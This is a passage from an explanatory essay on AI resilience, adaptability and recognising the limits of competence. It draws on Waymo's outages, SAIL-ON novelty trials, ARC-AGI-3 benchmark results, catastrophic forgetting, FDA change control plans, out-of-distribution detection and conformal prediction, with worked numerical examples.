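During the power cut, the cars stopped when they should have kept moving or pulled over, while at the roadworks they kept moving when they should have stayed out. Making cars ask for help less often would reduce the first kind of mistake but could increase the second. The freeway incidents may be unrelated to the update for power cuts, but they show why "more decisive" driving is not necessarily more resilient.

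For the service as a whole, leaving the freeways was a form of graceful degradation. Waymo gave up one function but could keep its cars running on ordinary streets, where speeds are lower. In California, however, a regulator imposed this reduced service after repeated incidents.

### The objection that resilience is too vague to specify

An engineer might object that resilience is a fashionable word, not a testable requirement. Some evidence supports this view. Moskalenko and colleagues quote many competing definitions published since 2005. Researchers who met at a German conference centre in September 2026 still had "a unified definition of resilience across disciplines" among their aims, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Resilient AI-Driven Software Systems*. On this view, companies should drop the word and specify ordinary properties such as crash rates and the share of time a service is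 available.

The objection is right about the bare word. "The fleet shall be resilient" tells an engineer nothing, and the example of Systems A and B shows that even a full performance curve can't settle which system is more resilient until somebody chooses a horizon. But "the fleet shall be reliable" is just as empty. Either requirement becomes testable once it names the function, the disruption, the lowest acceptable level and the time allowed for recovery. For a taxi fleet, it might read:

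*If half the cars request help within ten minutes, no car may stand in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, the emergency line must answer within 30 seconds, and normal service must resume within 12 hours.*

Most of these figures are invented, but the 30-second limit comes from a California law. Since 1 July 2026, the law has required driverless car companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. The ordinary properties don't replace such a requirement, because a fleet with few crashes and 99% availability over the year could still block every ambulance route on one evening.

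A harder form of the objection is that the requirement names a disruption, while resilience is supposed to cover disruptions nobody has named. Defining the disruption by its effect instead of its cause partly answers this. The test is the same whether half the cars request help because of a power cut, an earthquake or something no one has thought of. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency planning along these lines, covering lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews. Koopman told Insurance Journal that he wants regulators to demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A list of effects will never be complete, because effects can also be unexpected, but it is much shorter than a list of causes.

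Resilience also has a price, and somebody must decide how much to pay. Staff on standby and spare capacity cost money on every ordinary day. Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way of making the choice explicit:

overall value = η × normal performance + (1 − η) × resilience

where η (eta) is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one design scores 95 in normal operation and 60 for resilience, and another scores 90 and 80. The second is better whenever η is below 0.8. The formula doesn't reveal the right weight, and a company and a fire department would probably choose different ones.

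Outsiders must also be able to check the result. SFMTA has asked the state to require companies to disclose the number, duration and location of stoppages, and to test their emergency plans with city agencies, on the road if the agencies request it. Without the durations, San Francisco couldn't tell whether a fleet had kept to a two-minute limit.

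## Adaptability: changing in order to regain performance

Adaptability is a system's ability to change its own behaviour or its model of the world so that its performance recovers or improves in new conditions. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's engineers changed the fleet's software so that cars would no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights. The cars themselves had not adapted, because people had diagnosed the problem and made the change.

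Adaptability differs from both robustness and repair by developers. The program that looks up flight times by field name is robust to a reordered database, but if an update renames the "departure" field, it fails until a programmer corrects it. An adaptive program would detect that the old field was gone, look for another field containing times of day, check it against a few flights it had looked up earlier, and use the new name from then on.

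Holder and colleagues require an agent to regain performance with little experience of the new conditions. This rules out much of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and error, because it typically takes millions of attempts. A delivery robot that had to fall a million times to learn to walk on ice would not count as adaptable, even if it eventually walked well.

### How a system can change itself

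A language model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns during training, normally stay fixed while people use the model. An agent built on such a model can still adapt because its behaviour also depends on the text it receives and any files it can read.

The quickest way to adapt is to learn within the context window, the text a language model can take into account at once. Suppose an agent presses a key in an unfamiliar game. A red square moves up, and the harness adds the new picture to the window. The model's next output depends on everything in the window, so the agent can use the fact that this key moves the red square. The model itself has not changed, so the agent loses the lesson once that text leaves the window.

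An agent can keep what it has learned after its context window is cleared by saving it in notes or files. It reads these again when the window has filled up and the harness has cleared it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play puzzle games this way. Each agent tests its guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

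An agent can also build an explicit model of its environment, for example as a small computer program. Suppose pressing a key has moved a block one cell to the right five times in a row. The agent writes that rule into the program and uses it to predict the next picture. On the sixth press, the block stays where it is, beside a grey line. The prediction was wrong, so the agent adds a second rule that grey cells stop the block. Once the predictions have been correct for a while, the agent can search for a winning route inside the program before playing it in the real game, so that wrong turns during the search don't use up any moves.

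This technique is a form of program induction, which *Schema* (2026) applied to 25 puzzle games with 183 levels. The newest language models do something similar without a special design. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

The remaining method changes the weights during use. In ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. A system that uses test-time training treats those pairs as a small training set, adjusting the weights until the model turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It then runs the adjusted model on the new grid. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits this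 technique with a breakthrough in 2024, when it reached 53.5% on hidden puzzles. Progress was slower on the harder ARC-AGI-2, for which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task.

Test-time training can be cheap. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model learned from the example pairs of the same puzzles it then had to solve, without seeing the answers to those puzzles.

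A system can discard the changes to its weights after each puzzle, or keep them and build on them, as in continual learning. If it keeps them, one bad change can affect everything it does later.

### A SAIL-ON trial

SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme whose evaluators hid novelties from the agents' designers, also developed a way to measure adaptation. Before a trial, the agent being tested and a baseline agent, a strong conventional system that cannot adapt, both train on normal cases, such as ordinary games of Monopoly. They then play a series of games. Partway through, the evaluators change the game in one of the eight ways listed in the programme's novelty hierarchy, without telling the agents, and keep recording the results. They repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points.

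The agent also has to report suspected changes. Suppose that in 100 trials it reports a change too early 10 times, correctly reports it 75 times and misses it 15 times. Its false positive rate is 0.10 and its share of correctly detected trials is 0.75. The programme also counted the games between the change and the report, but only in correctly detected trials, so an agent that detects only obvious changes can appear very quick.

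Two formulas cover how well the agent copes. Holder and colleagues call the first one novelty reaction performance:

reaction performance = agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it

The other is the agent's share of the two systems' joint performance:

share = agent's performance after the change ÷ (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

A share of 0.5 means the agent did no better than the baseline. The evaluators calculate reaction performance over all games after the change and over the first tenth of them. They calculate the share over the same two periods and also over the last tenth, which indicates how well the agent performs in the end.

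Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it. An adaptive agent wins 65% of its games after the change, including 50% of the first tenth of those games and 72% of the last tenth. A robust agent wins 65% both before and after the change, because the change doesn't affect how it plays.

| | Adaptive agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wins after the change | 65% | 65% |
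| Wins in the first tenth | 50% | 65% |
| Wins in the last tenth | 72% | 65% |
| Reaction performance, overall | 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81 | 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81 |
| Reaction performance, first tenth | 50 ÷ 80 = 0.63 | 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81 |
| Share, overall | 65 ÷ 95 = 0.68 | 65 ÷ 95 = 0.68 |
| Share, last tenth | 72 ÷ 102 = 0.71 | 65 ÷ 95 = 0.68 |

The overall figures don't distinguish the two agents. Only the figures for the beginning and the end show that one of them adapted, though it had a worse start.

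Both formulas can mislead. Reaction performance compares the agent's performance after the change with the baseline's performance before it, not with the agent's own earlier performance. An agent that won 95% of its games before the change and 76% afterwards would score 0.95, despite losing a fifth of its wins and regaining none. The share is misleading when the baseline collapses, because if the baseline wins no games after the change, an agent that wins 2% gets a perfect share of 1. As with the robustness ratio, readers need the win rates themselves.

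### What the programme learned

In the programme's evaluations, how well an agent reacted to a change did not directly depend on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents, such as the robust agent, coped because their approach happened not to depend on the details that had changed. For example, a robot that measures its distance from the wall before every step will manage when somebody moves the wall, whether or not it registers the move.

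The teams built agents that could characterise a novelty correctly, but this ability did not significantly help the agents adapt either. Detection also takes time and computing power that the agent could use for playing, so designers have to balance the two. Detection has other uses, such as warning a person that the system may be unable to handle the situation.

The programme also found that an agent's ability to act on its surroundings affects how it adapts. A Monopoly-playing agent can test for a new rule by making a move, and it gets feedback every turn. A program that classifies photographs can't run such experiments and needs people to label the unfamiliar images, so how fast it adapts depends partly on how fast they respond.

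Holder and colleagues add that nobody has a clear way to predict how hard a novelty will be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. A change that ruins one agent's performance may not affect another's. They don't give the scores behind these lessons, so it is hard to judge how strong each effect was.

### ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules

The most prominent current test of adaptability is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, March 2026) describes it as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. It must find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

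The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers tried to make every game new. The games contain no letters, numbers or everyday symbols such as keys. The designers judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden for testing. They deliberately made the hidden games harder, with different mechanics.

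The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who are meeting the game for the first time:

level score = (human baseline ÷ actions used)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An agent that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which can offset a weaker score on another level. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

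The formula can give an agent that finishes the game a lower score than one that gets stuck. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while one that finishes the game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on every level scores only 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed to understand the game or that it was slow to do so.

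The human baseline comes from a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that at least two people solved each game without help. The slogan that humans score 100% is based on this result, but a typical person scores lower. In the published results for the 25 demonstration games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games.

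ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, then switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The median covers only players who finished the level. If five of ten people finish, the baseline is the third-best player of the ten.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

At its release, the benchmark was almost impossible for AI systems. The launch announcement reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI, and the highest release score in the technical report was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, a hidden set of 55 used for commercial models, and published two very different results. The December scores in the table are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

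| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

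Much smaller systems have made progress too. ARC Prize also runs a competition whose rules require entries to be open source and to run without internet access during the test, so they can't use a model like GPT-6. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, while the $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed. Frieder's agents, which adapt only through their context and own files, reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

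An earlier Tufa Labs entry won a mid-year prize with a 27-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The model played by writing and running short Python programs. ARC Prize notes that hand-crafted tools made it perform worse, and the team got better results by letting it improvise.

### Whether the model adapts or the whole system

The table has two columns because of a dispute over what an agent should be allowed to remember. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations into summaries, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

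OpenAI raised the matter in July after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 pictures fit within that limit. One level in the demonstration games takes a person about 50 actions, so an agent could lose the beginning of such a level before finishing it.

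When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize used a plain harness because the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model copes with something new, not how cleverly people have prepared it. Researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses around three of the games. The foundation then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers could not see at the time. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The strategies built into the harness evidently suited some games and were useless in others.

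This is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for the games, but it doesn't apply to general memory settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out harnesses made for it but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The results show how much memory contributes.

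| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The familiar scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were measured at different levels of effort. The gap is 35.9 points when both are measured at maximum effort and 59.8 points when both are measured at medium effort. Thinking longer helps a good deal if the model keeps losing its earlier thoughts, but hardly at all otherwise.

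Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that with the adapter the model scored 96.7% even when the effort was set to "none". If the setting does what its name suggests, there was little private reasoning to preserve in that run, so how the adapter handles the game's history must matter a lot too. Constantin also warns against a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first run used the adapter and the second used the standard harness.

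However, the headline "from a harness, not the model" overstates the harness's role. Between July and September, the score under the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter can't account for that increase. Memory also doesn't make every model an expert player, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with it, on the easier public games. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It preserves what the model has worked out, so it has less to preserve when the model is weak.

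Adaptability is therefore best treated as a property of the whole system, which includes the model, its memory and the software that connects them. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it is also a system, and it retains unusually little information. A company choosing an agent should look at results for the configuration it will run. If someone later turns off a memory setting to save money, the agent may lose much of its ability to adapt even though the model is the same.

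### How far success in games carries over

A score near 100% on 55 hidden games is strong evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar rules from a few actions. Memorising the demonstration games wouldn't be enough, because the hidden ones have different mechanics. However, a developer could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them until few puzzles of that kind are new to it. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the two earlier benchmarks. In one test, a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The foundation hid most of the new games for this reason, but it can't check what companies train their models on, so a high score doesn't rule out this kind of training.

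Even if the ability is real, it has only been shown in a convenient setting. Nothing in the games changes while the agent thinks. There is always a way to win, and reaching the next level confirms that the agent's approach worked. Mistakes waste a few actions or, at worst, force a restart. The scoring treats all actions alike, so a disastrous move counts the same as a pointless one. An agent that learns how a company's payment system works by pressing buttons could do a lot of damage and still count as efficient by this measure.

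ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out the hardest part of a SAIL-ON trial, which is working out that what the agent knows is no longer true. The ARC-AGI-3 agent is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it knows from the start that the game is new, and it has no old habits to unlearn. In a SAIL-ON trial, somebody changes the game without warning after the agent has mastered it. This is closer to what happens to a system in use, such as the flight program after a database update.

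In a related criticism, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that efficiency scores based on action counts don't test whether a system's reasoning changes appropriately when the task or the evidence does. Suppose two agents both finish a level in 12 moves, one because it worked out the rule and the other because a habit from similar games happened to fit. They would get the same score but behave differently if the rule changed halfway through.

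OpenAI offers some evidence from outside the benchmark, such as GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training cutoff. The setting is richer than a grid of coloured cells, but it is still a game. ARC Prize is already working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal describes as a test of creating new ideas and not just applying known ones.

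### Forgetting

Adapting can also make a system worse, as in catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 with a small neural network that had learned to add one to single digits. As it learned to add two, it lost the ability to do the earlier sums.

A model with only two weights can show why adapting to new conditions can erase old knowledge. A delivery robot predicts how long a trip will take by adding a number for the route and, if it is raining, a number for the rain. It has learned only from rainy trips, which take 10 minutes, and has settled on 5 for both numbers. During a dry month, the trip takes 9 minutes, so the robot raises the route number from 5 to 9. The rain number is not used on dry trips, so it stays at 5. On the next rainy day, the robot predicts 14 minutes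 instead of the correct 10 it predicted before the dry month.

A better solution existed all along: 9 for the route and 1 for the rain fit both kinds of weather. The robot would have found it if it had kept practising on some old rainy trips while it learned from the dry ones. Developers call this replay. It works well but requires them to store old data, which privacy rules may forbid. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published an alternative called elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to alter weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

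total loss = loss on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

The constant λ (lambda) sets how strongly the model retains what it learned earlier. For the robot, a high λ would keep the number for the route near 5, so the robot would still be right about rainy days but wrong about dry ones. No value of λ removes this trade-off between remembering and learning, although larger models have more capacity to do both.

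Agents that adapt through text forget when they lose that text, rather than through damage to their weights. GPT-5.6 Sol forgot this way when the harness deleted its oldest messages. Such forgetting is easier to repair because developers can save the text elsewhere.

### Learning from bad feedback

An adaptive system is only as good as the feedback it learns from, and its own actions can distort that feedback. For example, a hypothetical hospital system warns doctors when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It warns about 160 patients, 80 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. The doctors treat all 160 and prevent sepsis in 60 of those 80, so only 20 of the 160 develop it.

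The hospital's records show sepsis in only 20 of the 160 patients the system warned about. Half the warnings were right, but only one in eight appears right in the records because early treatment prevented the other cases. If the system learns from these records, it will greatly underestimate the risk that the warning signs indicate. If it warns only when the estimated risk is above 30%, it will stop warning about such patients, and some whom early treatment would have protected will develop sepsis. A system that never learned from its results would have kept giving good warnings. To learn safely from these records, a system would need to know which patients were treated and have an estimate of what would have happened to them without treatment.

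Written memory has the same weakness. If an agent records a false rule as confirmed, it may never test the rule again. One of the mid-year prizewinners that ARC Prize describes stops clicking on a type of object if earlier clicks on it changed nothing. This saves actions, but if a button works only after a door has opened, the agent will already have stopped clicking it. The damage is limited because the agent drops the conclusion at the end of the level. Letting lessons expire in this way is a simple protection against false ones, but the agent also has to relearn those that were correct.

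Opponents can also supply bad feedback on purpose. For example, spammers can use thousands of accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam", which trains the filter to let them through. The faster the filter adapts, the less time people have to notice the manipulation.

### Tests that no longer apply

Adaptation can also undermine the evidence used to approve a system, because a test result applies only to the version tested. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, but only if the system stays the same. If it performs 1,000 runs a day and updates its weights every night, no version completes more than 1,000 runs. Even a perfect record then gives each version a weaker bound of about 0.3%, and that version is no longer in use by the time anyone has calculated it.

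Agents that adapt through notes are easier to deal with because their weights stay as tested, and an operator can return them to the tested state by deleting the notes. However, an agent with a full set of notes may still behave in ways that tests without notes did not reveal.

One option is to forbid a system to change after approval. For a long time, regulators treated medical devices roughly this way. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns, this rule protects patients from bad updates but can also deprive them of good ones, because a manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place to avoid another review.

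The predetermined change control plan is the FDA's answer. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The guidance asks for three parts:

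- a description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether they are the same at every site
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the way it reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how they might affect one another

Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera. Its plan might allow retraining for other camera types if the new version finds at least 85% of diseased eyes in photographs from the new camera. The plan should also state how certain the company must be that the version meets this threshold. If the new version finds 90 of 100 diseased eyes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%, so the true rate could be below 85%. If it finds 270 of 300, the rate is still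 90%, but the interval starts at about 86.6%, so the version passes.

The number of attempts matters as well. An inadequate version might have a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck. If the company tries 20 inadequate versions, each on fresh photographs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. A plan that sets a pass mark but allows unlimited attempts therefore offers much less protection than it seems to, especially if the company reuses the same photographs each time and gradually fits the software to them.

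A change control plan suits foreseeable changes. The company knows that clinics will buy new cameras, even if it doesn't know which ones, so it can describe the change and the test in advance. It can't do this for a condition that nobody has anticipated. If clinics begin to use the software on premature babies, whose eyes look different and have different diseases, the plan doesn't cover adapting the software to them, and the company has to go back to the FDA. An agent that rewrites its own rules within minutes of encountering something new doesn't fit such a plan, unless the plan limits in advance what the agent may change.

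## Recognising the limits of competence

Software that grades photographs of adult eyes for diabetic disease can't immediately learn to examine premature babies. It can still avoid harm by detecting that it can't reliably grade a baby's photograph and passing the case to a doctor. In unknown conditions this may be the only good option, because the system isn't robust to the change and has neither the time nor the feedback to adapt. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer or act and passes the case on.

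Whether to abstain depends on three questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the system's answer is likely to be wrong, and whether the system should act on that answer. These invented cases for the eye software show that the answers can differ, though people often treat the three questions as one.

| Photograph | Unusual? | Answer likely to be wrong? | Act without a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
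| Healthy adult eye, familiar camera | No | No | Yes |
| Borderline early disease, familiar camera | No | Yes | No |
| Healthy adult eye, new camera with greener pictures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Premature baby's eye | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear disease, where the result leads straight to surgery | No | No | No |

The last row shows that even a confident, correct system may have to pass a case on, because a rare mistake would do so much harm. If the person who receives the case always gets it right, the system should pass it on whenever

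probability of error > cost of passing the case on ÷ cost of an error

If a doctor's review costs £10 and an error costs £400, the software should send the doctor every case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If an error costs only £50, the threshold rises to 20%. This rule depends on a reliable estimate of the chance of error, which is hardest to get in unfamiliar conditions.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

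Most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs reuse something that a classifier already computes. The simplest is its confidence. A classifier gives each class k a score z, then turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

A program that can only tell cats from dogs might score a photograph of an aeroplane 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Its confidence in "dog" would then be 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. That figure means only that the picture fits "dog" much better than "cat".

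In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no adjustment to a classifier's confidence scores can make them reliable for detecting unfamiliar images, because training doesn't require the classifier to learn what separates its classes from everything else. They tested 14 image models and found that thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. For example, a model may have low confidence in its label for an ordinary photograph of a dog on a sofa because the photograph fits two training classes. When such images were paired with unfamiliar ones, confidence scores correctly distinguished the two in only about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

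A second method uses distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and images of the same class tend to form a cluster. An input far from every cluster is suspicious. However, a network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features fell within the cat cluster, and distance detected the dogs barely better than chance (0.537, where chance is 0.5).

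Developers can also train several models and flag inputs on which they disagree. The underspecification results support this approach, since near-identical classifiers diverged on pixelated images. But disagreement measures uncertainty about which model fits the data, and more data reduces that uncertainty. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, all the models may classify an aeroplane as a dog. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse in one such experiment as they added familiar training data.

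A more direct approach is to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but even a perfect estimate may not give the best detector. Suppose familiar readings from a sensor follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve around 2. Given one reading of each kind, a detector that picks the less probable reading as the unfamiliar one is right 85.5% of the time, while one that picks the higher reading is right 92.1% of the time. The first rule does worse because it flags readings such as −2, which are improbable but almost certainly didn't come from the unfamiliar source. The second rule depends on knowing that unfamiliar readings will be high, and nobody has that knowledge about a condition they didn't anticipate.

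Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar images, but they still make errors. Even a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data had an irreducible detection error of over 5%, because some familiar and unfamiliar images had indistinguishable features. In one comparison, training a model to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy by over 10% on ordinary images with noise and similar changes, which the model should have coped with.

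### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the set is designed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose the eye software grades disease as "none", "mild" or "severe", and α is 10%. The developer takes 99 photographs with known grades that the software did not train on. For each, the developer calculates a score:

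score = 1 − confidence in the correct grade

The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.70. The software's set then includes every grade with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a confidence of at least 30%. If the confidences for a photograph are 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains "none" and "mild", and the software might pass the case to a doctor. If they are 95%, 4% and 1%, the set contains only "none".

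The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new photograph and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely, the new photograph's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct grade. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its sets will be too large to be much use.

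The guarantee that 90% of sets contain the correct grade is an average over all cases. If 80% of patients are adults and their sets contain the correct grade 99% of the time, the figure for children could be as low as 54%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single grade. If 70% of sets are of this kind and all the method's errors fall among them, 14% of these confident-looking answers are wrong.

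Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. If a clinic buys a new camera and the model tends to give the correct grade lower confidence on its images, the new nonconformity scores will usually rank near the top of the old ones. The prediction sets might then contain the correct grade only 70% of the time, and the software would give no warning. Under covariate shift, statisticians can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, but they need to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Weighting can't help with a premature baby whose disease isn't one of the three grades, because no possible set contains the right answer.

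### What the learnability theorems rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether it is mathematically possible for a detector to work without such assumptions. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, an algorithm is trained only on familiar examples and must then classify new familiar cases correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable if one algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

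A system can't learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if it must do so for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two may overlap, and then the same input can come from either. For example, a car's detector for European traffic signs can't flag a foreign sign as unfamiliar if it looks exactly like a European one.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even if they never overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved that this happens when the models have a limited capacity to draw complicated boundaries (a finite "VC dimension", which neural networks normally have) and can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. The training examples show some of the places where familiar inputs lie, but not where the familiar region ends, so a boundary that suits one kind of unfamiliar input can be wrong for another.

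Detection becomes possible under narrower assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible algorithm can, given enough examples, learn to accept what it has seen and reject everything else. But the number of examples it needs can grow with the number of possible inputs, which is enormous even for small photographs. Fang and colleagues also identify a compatibility condition for cases where the familiar data come from one of a limited number of distributions. A single model must be close to the best possible both on the familiar cases and on every kind of unfamiliar case that might accompany them.

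In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the requirement that the same number of examples be enough for every distribution, since complicated distributions may need more. They also asked when a developer can know in advance how many examples are enough.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable with enough examples? | Sufficient number known in advance? |
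|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the probabilities of one group vary smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
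| As above, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

In the second row, if the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is wider than 2 units, the detector can accept any input within 2 units of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

These theorems rule out a detector that works for all kinds of novelty with no assumption about them. They are consistent with the good results that detectors achieve on some benchmarks, because real data may have helpful properties such as a gap, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest. A developer can measure the gap between street scenes and X-rays, but not between street scenes and a hazard that no one has yet seen.

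### Passing on the right cases

A system can be useful without detecting every unusual input, provided it declines to answer most of the cases it would get wrong. Researchers measure this by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model would make 100 errors if it answered all 1,000 cases, but it declines to answer 200 of them. Its coverage is 80%, and its risk depends on how many of the 100 errors would have been in those 200 cases.

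| Errors among the 200 cases passed on | Errors among the other 800 | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (cases chosen at random) | 80 | 10% |
| 30 | 70 | 8.8% |
| 90 | 10 | 1.3% |

People check 200 cases in all three rows, so the difference comes from how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to check.

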